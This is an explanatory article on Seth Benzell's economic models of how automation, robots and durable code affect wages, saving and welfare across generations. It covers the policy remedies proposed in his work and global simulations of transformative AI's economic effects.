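# Seth Benzell's models of automation and his views on AI, growth and welfare

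## Who is Seth Benzell, and how could better robots make later generations poorer?

Seth G. Benzell is an economist at Chapman University who studies how automation affects wages, saving and later generations. He studied economics, physics and mathematics at Tulane University, then took a doctorate at Boston University under Laurence Kotlikoff, who studies how policy and technology shift income between generations. According to a Chapman University profile, Kotlikoff deeply influenced how Benzell thinks about theory and clear writing. Benzell's CV dates the doctorate to May 2017 (Benzell, 2019), but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where he is a fellow, gives 2016. He did postdoctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and joined Chapman's faculty in July 2020. His best-known paper is *Robots Are Us* (2015), written with Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs. He also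 hosts Justified Posteriors, a podcast on the economics of AI, with the economist Andrey Fradkin.

Much of Benzell's early work with these co-authors concerns immiserating growth, in which an improvement in technology leaves later generations worse off than they would have been without it. Better robots let a society make more from the same resources, so somebody must gain. In these models, the gain goes to the people who already own wealth when the better robots arrive, and they spend it before they die.

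### Why lower wages today mean less capital tomorrow

The argument depends on an overlapping-generations model, in which people of different ages live at the same time. In the simplest version, everyone lives for two periods of roughly thirty years each. The young work, spend part of their wages and save the rest. The old are retired and own all the capital in the economy. They spend both the capital and what it earns, and leave no inheritance. The share of their income that the young save is the saving rate, s. Under the preferences these papers assume, s does not depend on the return savers expect.

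Next period's capital therefore equals s times the income of today's young. If a new technology raises profits and cuts wages, the old consume more, the young save less, and the next generation starts with less capital. In *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times*, a note on his website, Sachs explains that this happens because young people mostly own their labour, older people mostly own financial wealth, and the young do the net saving.

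The problem disappears if a single household that lives forever replaces the generations. That household owns both the labour and the robots, so it gains more in profits than it loses in wages. If capital runs short, the interest rate rises and the household immediately saves more. For this reason, Benzell and colleagues call the overlapping-generations setting "common and crucial" to their results.

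Generous parents could have the same effect. Robert Barro showed in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (1974) that short lives don't change how people value future taxes, as long as gifts link each generation to the next. By the same reasoning, parents who cared enough about their descendants would pass down the windfall from robots.

### The 2012 forerunner

Sachs and Kotlikoff set out the basic argument in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), before Benzell joined them. They assumed that smart machines replace young, unskilled workers and help older, skilled ones. The young divide their savings between machines and their own training. Better machines cut the unskilled wage if they can easily replace unskilled workers (a high elasticity of substitution), but skilled workers are hard to replace and take a large share of income.

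In their numerical example, machines unexpectedly become ten times as efficient. The unskilled wage drops from 5.10 to 2.53 at once, then settles at 2.03. The generation that has just reached old age owns both the machines and the skills, and its index of lifetime welfare nearly doubles, from 5.76 to 11.22. The next generation scores 5.70. Every generation after that scores 4.58, about a fifth below the starting point. Total output still ends up higher, at 22.66 compared with 18.11 at the start, because the remaining machines are so productive. Later generations earn a very high return on their savings, but they have too little to save for that return to make up for the lost wages.

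In *Automation and Welfare* (2024), Ghazanchyan, Goumilevski and Mourmouras at the International Monetary Fund reworked this model to include parents who value their children's welfare. If parents are altruistic enough, bequests spread the gain and every generation can benefit. Otherwise, the young end up with lower income and consumption, much as in the original model. They note that about half of all households plan to leave an estate.

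For the argument to hold, though, parents would have to not only plan to leave an estate but give *more* because robots had cut their children's wages. Benzell and colleagues call the evidence against this kind of altruism very strong, although Kotlikoff co-wrote all the studies they cite as evidence. Sachs adds that as families get richer, they put a larger share of their income into bequests. If so, rich families would cushion their children, and the harm would fall on the children of the poor.

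### Robots that need no workers

*Robots: Curse or Blessing?* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) simplifies the story further. Its most basic model has one good, which people can either consume or invest, and two ways of making it. Older firms combine machines with workers. Robot firms need no labour, and each unit of robots produces Θ (theta) units of output, so Θ measures the robots' productivity. Machines and robots both wear out within one period, and savers invest in whichever earns more.

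While savers hold some of each, machines have to earn the same return as robots, which is Θ. When Θ rises, savers shift money out of machines and into robots until the machines that remain are scarce enough to earn the new, higher return. Each worker then has less machinery to work with and produces less. If a is capital's share of income in the machine-using firms, and other productivity terms equal one, the wage is

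w = (1 − a) × (a/Θ)^(a/(1 − a))

The wage varies as Θ to the power −a/(1 − a), so better robots always lower it. The total amount of capital does not appear in the formula. Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda (2018), in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, explain that Θ sets the interest rate and the number of workers is given, which together determine how many machines are profitable to keep. Any extra saving goes into more robots, which does not raise wages.

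Someone who starts work after the improvement faces a lower wage and a higher return on savings. For a small improvement of 1% in Θ, the wage falls by a/(1 − a) percent and the return rises by 1%. The higher return counts for less, because it applies only to the fraction s of income that the worker saves. Later generations therefore lose whenever

a/(1 − a) > s

Harm is more likely when a is high, because workers' output depends more on machines, and when s is low, because people who save little gain little from a better return. With a at 0.33, the young would have to save about 49% of their income to break even.

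We calculated the effects of a permanent rise in Θ from 2 to 3, using the paper's capital share of 0.33 and saving rate of 0.3. Annualized over thirty years, the return on savings rises from about 2.3% to 3.7%. The wage falls by about 18%. The generation that earned the old wage and retires just as the better robots arrive gains about 13% in lifetime welfare, equivalent to consuming 13% more throughout life. All later generations lose about 7.5%.

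Later generations in this example consume 18% less when young but 23% more in retirement. They are poorer in the sense that, by their own preferences, they are worse off overall. At the new interest rate, their predecessors' lifetime consumption would cost 90% of the old wage, but later generations earn only 82% of that wage.

The wage formula holds only while savers own some robots, which in this example requires Θ above about 1.64. Below that level, investing only in machines earns a higher return, so nobody builds robots. This threshold is the long-run return savers would earn without robots, and it equals a/(1 − a) divided by s. The condition for harm therefore holds in any version of this economy where savers, before robots, got back more than they put in, which makes harm the normal case within the model. This result assumes that robots make exactly the same good as workers and that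 nothing else raises wages in the meantime.

### Why a tax on retirees can leave every generation better off

Better robots let the economy produce more from a given stock of capital. But people save out of their wages, so in the example capital shrinks by 18% along with wages. Sachs and colleagues propose to prevent this by taxing the capital income of the old and giving the proceeds to the young.

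The government sets the grant equal to the fall in the wage. The young then have the same income as before the robots improved, so they save the same amount and the capital stock holds steady. With the same capital, the same workers and better robots, total output must rise. The young receive what they did before, so the old receive the whole increase, even after paying the tax. Each generation therefore has the same income in youth as before and a better return on its savings in retirement.

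In the example, a tax of about 30% on capital income pays for the grant, and every generation from the first retirees onward gains about 5.6%. We again calculated the table's figures ourselves, setting each quantity at 100 before the robots improve.

| | Period when robots improve, no policy | Every later period, no policy | All periods from the improvement on, with tax and grant |
|---|---|---|---|
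| Income of the young | 82 | 82 | 100 |
| Capital stock | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Total output | 107 | 97 | 107 |
| Lifetime welfare of that period's retirees | 113 | 92.5 | 105.6 |

The scheme relies on savers not saving less when the government taxes their returns, which holds here only because of the preferences the model assumes. The first retirees must also give up more than half of the gain they would otherwise have had, and markets won't make them do so. Sachs and Kotlikoff had suggested a cruder remedy in 2012, in which the state takes some of the machines from the old just once, keeps them, and pays most of the income from them to each new generation of workers.

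### When workers make something that robots cannot

Sachs and colleagues regard the single good as an important weakness, because people also pay for things robots cannot do, such as some creative work and personal services that depend on human contact. Their second model therefore has two goods. Robots can make one of them, which is also used for investment. Only people, working with machines, can make the other. Consumers spend a fixed share of their budget on each.

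The earlier result still holds for modest improvements in robots. As long as both robots and workers make the automatable good, better robots draw investment away from machines and lower wages. If the two goods need machinery to the same degree, the condition for harm is the same as above. If the human-made good needs less machinery, harm is less likely, because its producers lose less when savers invest in robots instead.

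Things change once robots are so productive that workers stop making the automatable good and all make the one that robots cannot. Better robots make retirees richer, and retirees spend a fixed share of that extra income on the human-made good. The number of workers cannot grow, so the price of what they make rises. If it rises enough, wages rise too. Higher wages lead to more saving and therefore more robots, which make the next generation of retirees richer still.

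Whether this cycle continues depends on Θ. In the robots-only phase, capital is multiplied by a fixed factor each period. That factor is proportional to Θ and also rises with the saving rate. With the values in the paper's second simulation (a saving rate of 0.3, capital shares of 0.33 and an even split of spending between the two goods), we calculate that the factor exceeds one when Θ is above about 7.6. Growth then continues without limit, even though the workforce never grows. Making human workers more productive at making their good would not speed up growth, because the price of that good would fall by just as much.

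As robots improve, welfare can rise and fall several times before lasting growth begins. Sachs and colleagues simulated an economy in which robots improve every five periods. Each of the first two improvements benefits one generation and then leaves its successors worse off than before. The third drives workers out of the automatable sector, but Θ is still too low to sustain growth. Wages drop, so saving drops, and in the next period capital is scarce enough for firms to hire people in that sector again. Wages and saving then recover, and robots replace the workers again. Generations that work in a high-wage period and retire in a robot period are better off than those that do the reverse, so good and bad luck alternate. Lasting growth starts only with the fourth improvement. Sachs and colleagues call this pattern of welfare a "noisy U", and they found transfers between generations that would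 have made every generation better off than if the government had banned robots.

The upward arm of the U depends heavily on the fixed spending shares. People spend the same part of their budget on human work however cheap the robots' output becomes, so workers always have a claim on that growing output. Sachs and colleagues say they have no strong intuition about whether real demand would behave this way. They write that the harm would be larger if cheaper robot-made goods drew spending away from human work, and smaller if spending moved towards it.

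## How does "Robots Are Us" work, and when does it predict harm?

The models described so far take better robots as given, but in *Robots Are Us*, people write the software that later competes with them. The October 2018 revision by Benzell and colleagues describes an economy with two goods, which they call corn and prayer. Corn stands for anything that machines can mass-produce. Firms make it from physical capital and code, and people can consume it or invest it. Prayer stands for personal and artisanal services. Workers produce it without machines, and people consume it immediately.

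Low-tech workers can only make prayer. High-tech workers can make prayer or write code, and they move to whichever pays more, so both jobs end up paying them the same. Code here means all durable instructions and software that help produce goods, measured by usefulness and not by length. The stock of code follows the equation

A(t) = δA(t−1) + zH(t)

A(t) is the stock of code in period t, H(t) is the number of coders, and z is the productivity of each coder. The code retention rate, δ, is the share of last period's code that remains useful. A period lasts 30 to 40 years. If δ is zero, every generation has to write all its code from scratch. If δ is 0.7, firms need to replace only about 1% of their code each year.

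In this model, old code does exactly the same job as new code. Benzell and colleagues give the example of Junior, the 2013 world computer chess champion. Once a program can beat every human player, nobody needs to pay programmers to write another one for that purpose.

Coders earn money by renting out their new code and by selling the rights to whatever part of it will survive. Young people buy those rights as a way of saving for retirement, which means that their savings have two possible uses:

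s × income of the young = next period's physical capital + value of surviving code

So longer-lasting code can reduce physical capital both by lowering the wages that people save from and by absorbing part of their savings, which crowds out investment.

### From boom to bust

Each simulation starts with a permanent rise in δ, which an invention such as the silicon chip might cause. Code now lasts longer, so coders' pay rises and high-tech workers leave prayer to write code. Prayer usually becomes scarcer and more expensive, which can raise low-tech wages too.

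As old code accumulates, firms eventually need new code only to replace code that is no longer useful, so they hire fewer coders. High-tech workers return to making prayer, and its price falls. With lower wages, the young save less and physical capital shrinks. Code is less productive when there is less capital to use it with, so coders' pay falls further.

In the main harmful case, δ rises from 0 to 0.7 and the saving rate is 0.2. Both kinds of worker are equally good at making prayer, so they all earn the same wage. National income peaks 7.8% above its starting level and ends 4.2% below it. Wages rise 7.6% at first but end 24.8% down. The first young generation earns the higher wages, and its lifetime welfare rises 14.2%. People who have already retired are about as well off as before, while the welfare of those born in the long run falls 16.5%.

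The economy ends up with over 50% more code but about 65% less physical capital. The 24.8% fall in wages understates the fall in saving, because it accounts for prayer becoming cheaper, and only corn can become capital. Measured in corn, wages fall by about 43%, so the young have that much less to invest. The model's equations also imply that about 39% of their savings now goes into old code, whereas previously all of it went into physical capital.

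Benzell and colleagues summarize this as "supply reduces demand", meaning that young people can afford to buy less capital. In the model, everyone has a job and all goods are sold.

### What decides whether later generations lose?

If the saving rate is 0.85 and everything else stays the same, national income ends 16.8% higher, although wages still end 2.2% lower and physical capital 35.8% lower. As in the simpler robot model, a higher return can make up for lower wages if people save enough.

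In these two cases, long-run lifetime welfare is proportional to the wage times R^s, where R is the total return on savings (what savers get back per unit saved) and s is the saving rate. With s at 0.2, the total return rises by about 69%, but this adds only 11% to welfare, far too little to make up for the lower wage. With s at 0.85, a 22% rise in the return adds 18%. Benzell and colleagues don't give a break-even saving rate, but solving their equations with the other settings unchanged gives about 0.48, which is a large share of wages to save.

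They also ran simulations from a middle case, in which s is 0.5, δ rises to 0.5, and high-tech and low-tech workers make each other more productive when they produce prayer. The table gives the long-run changes in lifetime welfare when one setting differs from this case.

| Setting | High-tech workers | Low-tech workers |
|---|---|---|
| Middle case | −1.0% | +18.8% |
| Saving rate of 0.1 | −22.4% | +0.8% |
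| Saving rate of 0.9 | +10.5% | +26.5% |
| Code and capital harder to substitute (elasticity 0.8) | −9.3% | +13.6% |
| Code and capital easy to substitute (elasticity 10; δ rises to 0.7) | +31.4% | +43.2% |
| Coders also become 50% more productive | +21.0% | +45.2% |

In these simulations, automation mainly harms the high-tech workers who write code. Low-tech workers gain because high-tech workers return to service work, such as prayer, and make them more productive.

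Easy substitution between code and physical capital protects both groups. If code can do whatever capital does, a shortage of capital matters little. With perfect substitutes, adding code also doesn't make the next unit less valuable, so coders' pay doesn't fall as code accumulates, and there is no drop in wages to reduce saving. In the run with an elasticity of 10, physical capital ends 87% lower and everybody still gains. But δ also rises more in this run, which may explain part of the gain and makes the run hard to compare with the others.

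A rise in z helps everyone, because it makes living coders more productive. A rise in δ preserves more of the work of people who have retired or died, and today's coders have to compete with it. By the same reasoning, Benzell and colleagues warn against restricting the supply of labour to raise wages, for instance with a higher minimum wage, because total labour income would fall and so would saving. But their model has neither unemployment nor employers who can hold wages down, so it's a poor guide to what a real minimum wage would do.

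A high saving rate doesn't always prevent harm. In one run with the saving rate, s, at 0.7, the share of spending that goes to prayer drops from a half to a quarter at the same time as code becomes more durable. National income ends 30.3% lower, and physical capital 85.8% lower. As in the earlier robot models, the outcome depends heavily on whether people keep spending on human work.

The size of the rise in δ is also uncertain because, as Benzell and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how quickly code loses its usefulness across the economy. US tax rules give licensed software a useful life of three years, which would leave almost no useful code after a generation. But some older nuclear reactors still run programs written more than fifty years ago.

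Another doubt is whether old code replaces new code. Equitable Growth's February 2015 comment, *Is a line of code more like a factory or a painting?*, pointed out that nobody needs to write Tetris again, yet companies still pay people to make new video games. New films also have a healthy market, despite more than a century of old ones. The more people want new code for its own sake, the milder the bust would be.

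### Should firms share code freely?

In the model so far, only one firm at a time can use a given piece of code, but in practice many firms can often use the same software at once. To study this, Benzell and colleagues let new firms enter the corn business by paying a fixed cost, and those that enter get some code free. These simulations use a smaller rise in δ, from 0 to 0.25, and a saving rate of 0.5, so their results are not directly comparable with the harmful case above.

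Suppose first that coders can license their old code to every firm at once. Everyone's long-run welfare rises by 11.5%, although people already retired at the start lose 2.6%. Wages hold up because new firms enter until the free code they receive is worth exactly the fixed cost. The amount of free code never changes, so the value of each unit of code can't change either. As code accumulates, the number of firms falls (by 20.8% in the long run) instead of coders' pay.

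If all old code becomes free, each new firm receives more free code as the stock grows. More firms enter, and each unit of code becomes less valuable. Coders also lose the income from selling future rights, and the high-tech wage ends 23.4% lower. High-tech workers lose 9.7% in welfare while low-tech workers gain 8.0%, though Benzell and colleagues say it is easy to find settings in which both lose. Free code has the advantage of not crowding out physical capital, because nobody spends savings on buying it. It also leaves the economy with 43.4% more firms, which matters to anyone worried about a few companies dominating AI.

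The case for licensing depends on free entry. Benzell and colleagues examined free entry for code that only one firm can use at a time. They noted that accumulating code could again push wages down if a few large companies kept newcomers out, or if entry became more expensive as the number of firms grew. Licensing rights might well help large companies keep newcomers out.

Benzell and colleagues' preferred remedy is to tax the high-skilled workers who gain from the boom and invest the proceeds, so that capital and wages don't fall later. They say this could benefit every generation, but they do not simulate it. The tax in the earlier robot model fell on retirees' capital income, but in "Robots Are Us" the first retirees gain almost nothing, and the windfall goes to young coders.

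### Could people keep finding new work?

The best-known objection to this kind of pessimism is that technology also creates work. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled this idea in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, explain that in that model machines take over existing tasks while new, more complex tasks appear that only people can perform. Low wages make it less profitable to automate work and more profitable to invent new work for people. In the long run the two processes advance at the same rate, wages rise and the labour share returns to its original level.

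In an undated essay, *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff replies that AI is already helping to invent products, including drugs, and that very few people can invent new tasks. He also objects that Acemoglu and Restrepo assume a single household that lives forever, which rules out this kind of harm.

His first point doesn't fully answer the objection. Kotlikoff describes the model as one in which only people can *invent* new tasks, but in Berg and colleagues' account, demand for labour holds up because only people can *perform* them. An AI that invents a service people have to deliver creates work for them. The optimistic result fails if machines can do the new tasks as soon as anyone thinks of them.

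Benzell and colleagues give a partial answer in an appendix, where workers can write software that replaces either labour or capital. Later generations lose if labour-replacing software becomes more durable, and gain if capital-replacing software does. They lose even with a saving rate of 0.8 and an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of about 21, so the protections that worked in the main model can fail here. But the appendix model includes no new tasks reserved for people, so it does not settle the main disagreement.

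### What if workers aren't the ones who save?

Berg and colleagues have a different objection, which I find more damaging to the saving mechanism.

In *Robots Are Us*, all new saving comes out of wages, yet most regular wage earners in the US live from one pay cheque to the next. In another model, workers save nothing and the owners of capital do all the investing. Robots compete with workers but make traditional capital, such as buildings and other machinery, more productive. Owners respond by investing in more of it, which eventually raises the demand for labour. Income per person ends 30% to 240% higher, depending on the version, but inequality gets worse in every version. In the benchmark version, real wages fall at first and then recover, though the recovery "can easily take generations".

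Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, reverses the link between automation and saving. Workers again own no assets, but capital owners accept a lower return as they grow wealthier. AI moves income towards these owners, who save more, so the economy can sustain a larger stock of capital. Workers' share of income falls, but their wages rise because they have more conventional capital to work with. The economy reaches this outcome only if investors first overvalue AI for long enough to build the capital. If the boom ends too soon, the economy slips back. Caballero's figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate its size.

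Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which saving from the income of capital and "artificial labour" covers all the investment that further automation needs. Artificial labour is AI that works like a person but that people can own and accumulate like a machine. Before breakaway, automation can undermine itself by cutting the wages that help finance it, much as in *Robots Are Us*. After that, it no longer needs workers' saving. Breakaway can never happen in *Robots Are Us*, because retirees save nothing.

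In these models, a low saving rate among workers shrinks capital only if the owners who receive the extra income also fail to save it. If the owners do save it, the argument that the economy becomes poorer no longer holds, but workers can still lose. Edhan and Hellman find that more artificial labour lowers total labour income if its elasticity of substitution with human labour exceeds one divided by capital's share of income. With a capital share of one third, the threshold is 3.

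Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, also finds that wages fall only if AI can replace labour very easily, beyond a threshold he places well above standard estimates. His model has overlapping generations, so that feature alone does not produce harm. His threshold concerns substitution between AI and labour, while the substitution that protects workers in *Robots Are Us* is between code and physical capital. Benzell and colleagues assume that old code perfectly replaces the work of new coders, which is the least favourable assumption for coders. Yango also studies an improvement in AI that fades over time, whereas theirs is permanent.

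Capital can also shrink for other reasons. In Bayraktar (2026), *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, households plan over an unlimited future but cannot insure themselves against losing their skills. Automation lowers long-run capital and consumption if it displaces many low-skilled workers, makes reskilling harder, makes old equipment obsolete and sends its profits to a narrow group, but raises both under more favourable assumptions. Bayraktar calls the bad case a stress test, and in a rough comparison with US data he finds the economy near the boundary between the bad and favourable cases.

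### Is the problem too little saving or too little spending?

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) make a careful version of the common argument that automation will leave companies without customers. Their argument differs from the one in *Robots Are Us*. Suppose ten equal firms sell to the same workers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole cost saving but suffers only a tenth of the resulting loss in sales. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the ten together, even if all of them foresee the result, and both workers and owners lose. A single firm with no rivals would not automate too much in this way, because it would bear the full loss in sales.

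Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that Benzell and colleagues do not model this rivalry between firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's own model has no capital stock for later generations to inherit. It treats income that owners don't spend on the firms' products as lost demand, while in *Robots Are Us* unspent income pays for new capital. The two groups therefore propose different remedies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing each automated task by the amount of sales that other firms lose as a result. They find that taxing capital income would not change how much firms automate. Benzell and colleagues want to tax the winners and invest the money, which would not stop firms from racing to automate.

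### Why has no journal published it?

*Robots Are Us* first appeared as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in February 2015. In that version, Benzell and colleagues asked whether smart machines could "put the economy out of business" and wrote that the machines "undermine their customer base". They dropped both phrases from the 2018 abstract and wrote of people being worse off in the long run. In the 2018 revision, they also added the appendix on labour-replacing and capital-replacing software and removed an extension in which firms chose between production methods.

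About a decade after the paper was written, Kotlikoff reported that one journal after another had rejected it as "too conjectural". He thinks economists prefer the Acemoglu and Restrepo model because it is mathematically elegant and has a happy ending. This is a co-author's account of his own rejections, and the referees' complaint had some basis, because the simulations range from large losses to large gains depending on saving and substitution rates that the paper assumes rather than estimates. In October 2026, Edhan and Hellman were still citing it as a working paper.

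## Do the data and simulations of the world economy bear this out?

In the 2018 revision of *Robots Are Us*, Benzell and colleagues compared their predictions with US data. They predicted that as code becomes more durable, the labour share will eventually fall, and software and other intangible assets will make up more of the country's wealth. Both happened. The labour share fell by about 5 to 6 percentage points between 1975 and 2014, depending on how one counts self-employment income. Software grew from almost nothing in 1960 to over 1.5% of US fixed assets. Among S&P 500 companies, intangible assets rose from 17% of market value in 1975 to 84% in 2015.

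Other theories also predict a falling labour share, which some economists attribute to the accumulation of machinery and others to rising property values. Physical capital and interest rates provide a harder test, because in the model's harmful case capital per worker falls and the interest rate rises. US capital per worker grew by an average of 2.5% a year from 1985, although it shrank by 0.5% a year after 2011. Benzell and colleagues object that this measure counts intellectual property as capital, so physical capital did worse than the figures suggest. But interest rates after inflation fell steadily from the mid-1980s, the opposite of what the model predicts. All these series end by 2018, so they cover computers and older software but not the AI boom that followed.

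### Why did interest rates fall?

Falling interest rates are hard to explain with most models of automation. If firms find a profitable new use for machines, they should compete for savings and push rates up. Benzell and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson offered an explanation in *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius* (2019), which they reworked with Saint-Jacques in *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks* (2021). In the later paper, the three argue that firms need a third input besides ordinary capital and labour, and that digital technology cannot multiply it.

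Suppose a company needs people who can work out what to do with its computers and staff, and very few can. If computers and staff become more plentiful but these people don't, each extra computer or employee adds less output. Wages and the return on capital can then both fall, while these few people earn more. This happens only if computers and staff are poor substitutes for them. The scarce input could also be a company's hard-to-copy way of working, or a position that only one firm can hold, such as owning the social network that everyone already uses.

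Benzell and colleagues say that adding this input to *Robots Are Us* would make interest rates fall without changing its other results. That would be worse for later generations than the original model, in which a higher return on savings partly makes up for lower wages.

The evidence for the bottleneck is thin. From the shape of the US pay distribution, Benzell and colleagues estimate that about 3% of workers have belonged to a "superstar economy" since 1980, and that this group's share of national income almost doubled by 2016. They then add the business income they cannot attribute to ordinary labour or capital. They calculate capital's income by multiplying the capital stock by the return investors require, which they infer from interest rates. On this measure, capital's share of income in US non-financial companies fell from 29.5% in 1984 to 17.1% in 2012.

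But when interest rates fall for any reason, this method shrinks capital's measured income and enlarges the leftover, so the leftover can't show that a bottleneck *caused* rates to fall. The economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman think it more likely that interest rates are a poor guide to what capital costs. Benzell and colleagues reply that accounting profits and price mark-ups, which don't depend on the interest rate, also rose. This supports the claim that profits grew, but it doesn't tie the growth to digital technology. Their direct tests, whose results they call "suggestive", link investment in information technology to chief executives' pay, and cheap capital to the income share of the top 1%.

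### A model of the whole world economy

Benzell's later work explains low interest rates without a bottleneck. *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021) uses an overlapping-generations model of 17 regions that together produce 98% of world output. Each region has people aged 0 to 100, at three skill levels, and its population follows United Nations projections. People work, raise children, save for retirement and pay taxes. They leave bequests only because they don't know when they will die.

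Firms in each region make a single good according to the formula

Q = T × K^a × L₁^b₁ × L₂^b₂ × L₃^b₃

Q is output, T is general productivity, K is capital, and L₁, L₂ and L₃ are low-, middle- and high-skilled labour, with capital and labour adjusted for how productive they are. The exponents add up to one, and each equals that input's share of income. For the US in 2017, capital's exponent, a, is 0.341, and the exponent for each type of labour is 0.22. About three quarters of the world's adults are low-skilled, and about 5% are high-skilled.

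Automation changes the exponents. If the trends of 1980 to 2017 continue, the exponents for the US frontier technology in 2050 will be 0.369 for capital, 0.161 for low-skilled labour, 0.205 for middle-skilled labour and 0.264 for high-skilled labour. Each year, firms in a region use either the frontier technology or their 2017 technology, whichever produces more. A larger exponent on capital raises output only where capital is plentiful relative to labour, after adjusting both for productivity. Benzell and colleagues set the size of the benefit using a study of French factories, in which a one-point rise in capital's share was associated with 0.3% more output from the same inputs.

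Capital moves to wherever it earns the most after corporate tax, so automation in one region affects all the others. A computer solves the model by starting with guesses for labour and capital in every future year. It works out wages and returns, recalculates how much people would work and save, and repeats these steps until supply matches demand.

In the simulation, the US and other rich regions automate immediately, China starts in 2027, and India never does. By 2050, US output is 5.1% higher than it would be without automation, and world output is 3.4% higher. Japan and its richer neighbours gain 12.9%. Mexico's output is 3.6% lower, because investors move their money to automating countries, leaving it with 9.2% less capital.

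Automation leaves 71.5% of adults alive in 2050 worse off, even though the world produces more. Among low-skilled workers the share is 85.7%, while 92.5% of high-skilled workers gain. The average worker's lifetime welfare falls by 0.9%. In the US, welfare falls by 12.8% for low-skilled people born in 2020 and rises by 24.2% for high-skilled people born that year.

Benzell and colleagues also give a figure for low-skilled US wages that is easy to misread. They write in their introduction that these wages fall 22.8% between 2017 and 2050, but in their results they give almost the same number, 22.9%, as the gap in 2050 between wages with and without automation. The equations support the second reading. The low-skilled share of income drops by 27% while output is 5% higher, so the wage is about 23% lower than it would otherwise have been. General productivity grows over the same period, so the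 wage need not fall in absolute terms. In the 2026 version of the model, it rises by about 16% between 2017 and 2050.

The losses depend heavily on the assumption that new technology favours the high-skilled. When Benzell and colleagues assume instead that capital gains equally at the expense of all three groups, US output rises by 6.1% and low-skilled Americans born between 1990 and 2050 gain 0.8% to 4.3%.

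They also tested what would happen if India forced its firms to automate. Output would rise by up to 1.5%, mainly because capital would come back and poorer workers would work longer hours. Low-skilled Indians would lose 11% to 20% of their lifetime welfare.

### Why the harmful saving effect nearly disappears

In the 2021 model, Benzell and colleagues find that the harmful saving effect described in *Robots Are Us* is "relatively unimportant". In a summary for VoxEU, a site where economists explain their research, they write that lower growth through this route "isn't particularly likely".

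The main reason is that American workers together earn about as much as they would have without automation, since the US labour share falls only from 65.9% to 63.1% and output is 5.1% higher. Most of what low-skilled workers lose goes to high-skilled workers, who also save for retirement.

Capital is abundant because populations are ageing and Chinese and Indian households save a great deal. The world return on capital would fall from 6.0% in 2017 to 2.8% in 2050 without automation, and to 3.2% with it. Retirees therefore receive only a small windfall from automation, and over time the world accumulates more capital with automation than without it.

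These figures also weaken the interest-rate objection to *Robots Are Us*. Automation can push rates up while ageing and Asian saving push them down by more, so the mechanism may be present but small even when rates fall.

But the global model tests only part of the mechanism. People in the model can save by owning physical capital, government debt or claims on fossil fuels. They cannot buy old code, so code cannot crowd out investment in machines, and old software cannot compete with the people who write new software. The 2021 result is good evidence that automation at its historical pace would not shrink saving much, but much weaker evidence about very durable software.

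### A basic income that leaves no generation worse off

Even if saving holds up, low-skilled Americans still lose in the baseline. Benzell and colleagues therefore designed a basic income for every adult, paid on top of existing welfare programmes. It would pay about $250 a month in 2025 and $650 in 2050, in 2017 dollars. It would cost less at first, then between 3.9% and 5.1% of US GDP.

The government would borrow to pay for the scheme during the first 20 years, because older workers gain little from automation and would otherwise pay for it just before retiring. The government would then raise income tax rates by 10 to 14 percentage points for the high-skilled and 3.5 to 5 points for the middle-skilled. US output in 2050 would be 2.3% lower than with automation alone, but still higher than without automation.

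Every generation of Americans would then do at least as well as without automation. Low-skilled people born after 1990 would roughly break even, while high-skilled people born in 2050 would gain 4.5% instead of 24.2%.

Taxing companies would not work nearly as well. Capital would leave the country, and low returns would leave less profit to tax, so the corporate tax rate would have to approach 100%. The plan also relies on cheap government borrowing, and faster automation would make that less available.

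### What if automation went ten times faster?

In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) used the model to study a much larger change, in which capital's share of US income rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060. They report in their summary that this raises US output in 2050 by 71% and leaves world output "virtually unchanged", though elsewhere in the study they put the US gain at 75%.

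Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, ran a faster version with newer population forecasts. In their simulations, capital's share stops rising in 2050, at 59.6%, rather than in 2060 as in the 2024 study. The earlier date probably helps explain their larger gain in US output by 2050, which is 90%. The table compares the transformative AI scenario with their baseline, in which automation continues at its historical pace.

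| | Change in output, 2050 | Change in output, 2100 | Share of world output in 2100, baseline | Share of world output in 2100, transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +90% | +115% | 14.4% | 25.3% |
| China | −17% | +39% | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −20% | −23% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| World | +2% | +23% | 100% | 100% |

World output hardly changes at first because capital is scarce. The US draws in investment that would have gone elsewhere, and people who expect to be richer later save less now. China adopts the frontier technology in 2042 instead of 2024 because labour is still cheap and capital is now expensive. In 2100, the world return on capital is 6.1%, compared with 1.6% in the baseline.

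Benzell and colleagues note that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) derive a test from this mechanism. If investors expected transformative AI, people should already be borrowing against their future wealth, and long-term real interest rates should reflect it.

The forecast of American dominance depends heavily on Benzell and colleagues' assumptions that China's general productivity in 2100 will still be only about three quarters of the US level and that US immigration will continue. In the baseline, ending immigration in 2025 would cut the US share of world output in 2100 from 14.4% to 9.2%.

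In the US, Benzell and Ye find that low-skilled people born in 2020 gain 49% in lifetime welfare and high-skilled people gain 70%. But if AI strongly favours the high-skilled, the low-skilled share of national income falls from 22% to 4%, and every low-skilled generation born before 2060 loses. US output also rises only half as much, because the scarcity of high-skilled workers becomes a bottleneck on growth.

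In the simulations, the lasting fall in output happens in regions such as sub-Saharan Africa, which lose capital to countries that automate. The saving problem from *Robots Are Us* does not leave later Americans generally poorer.

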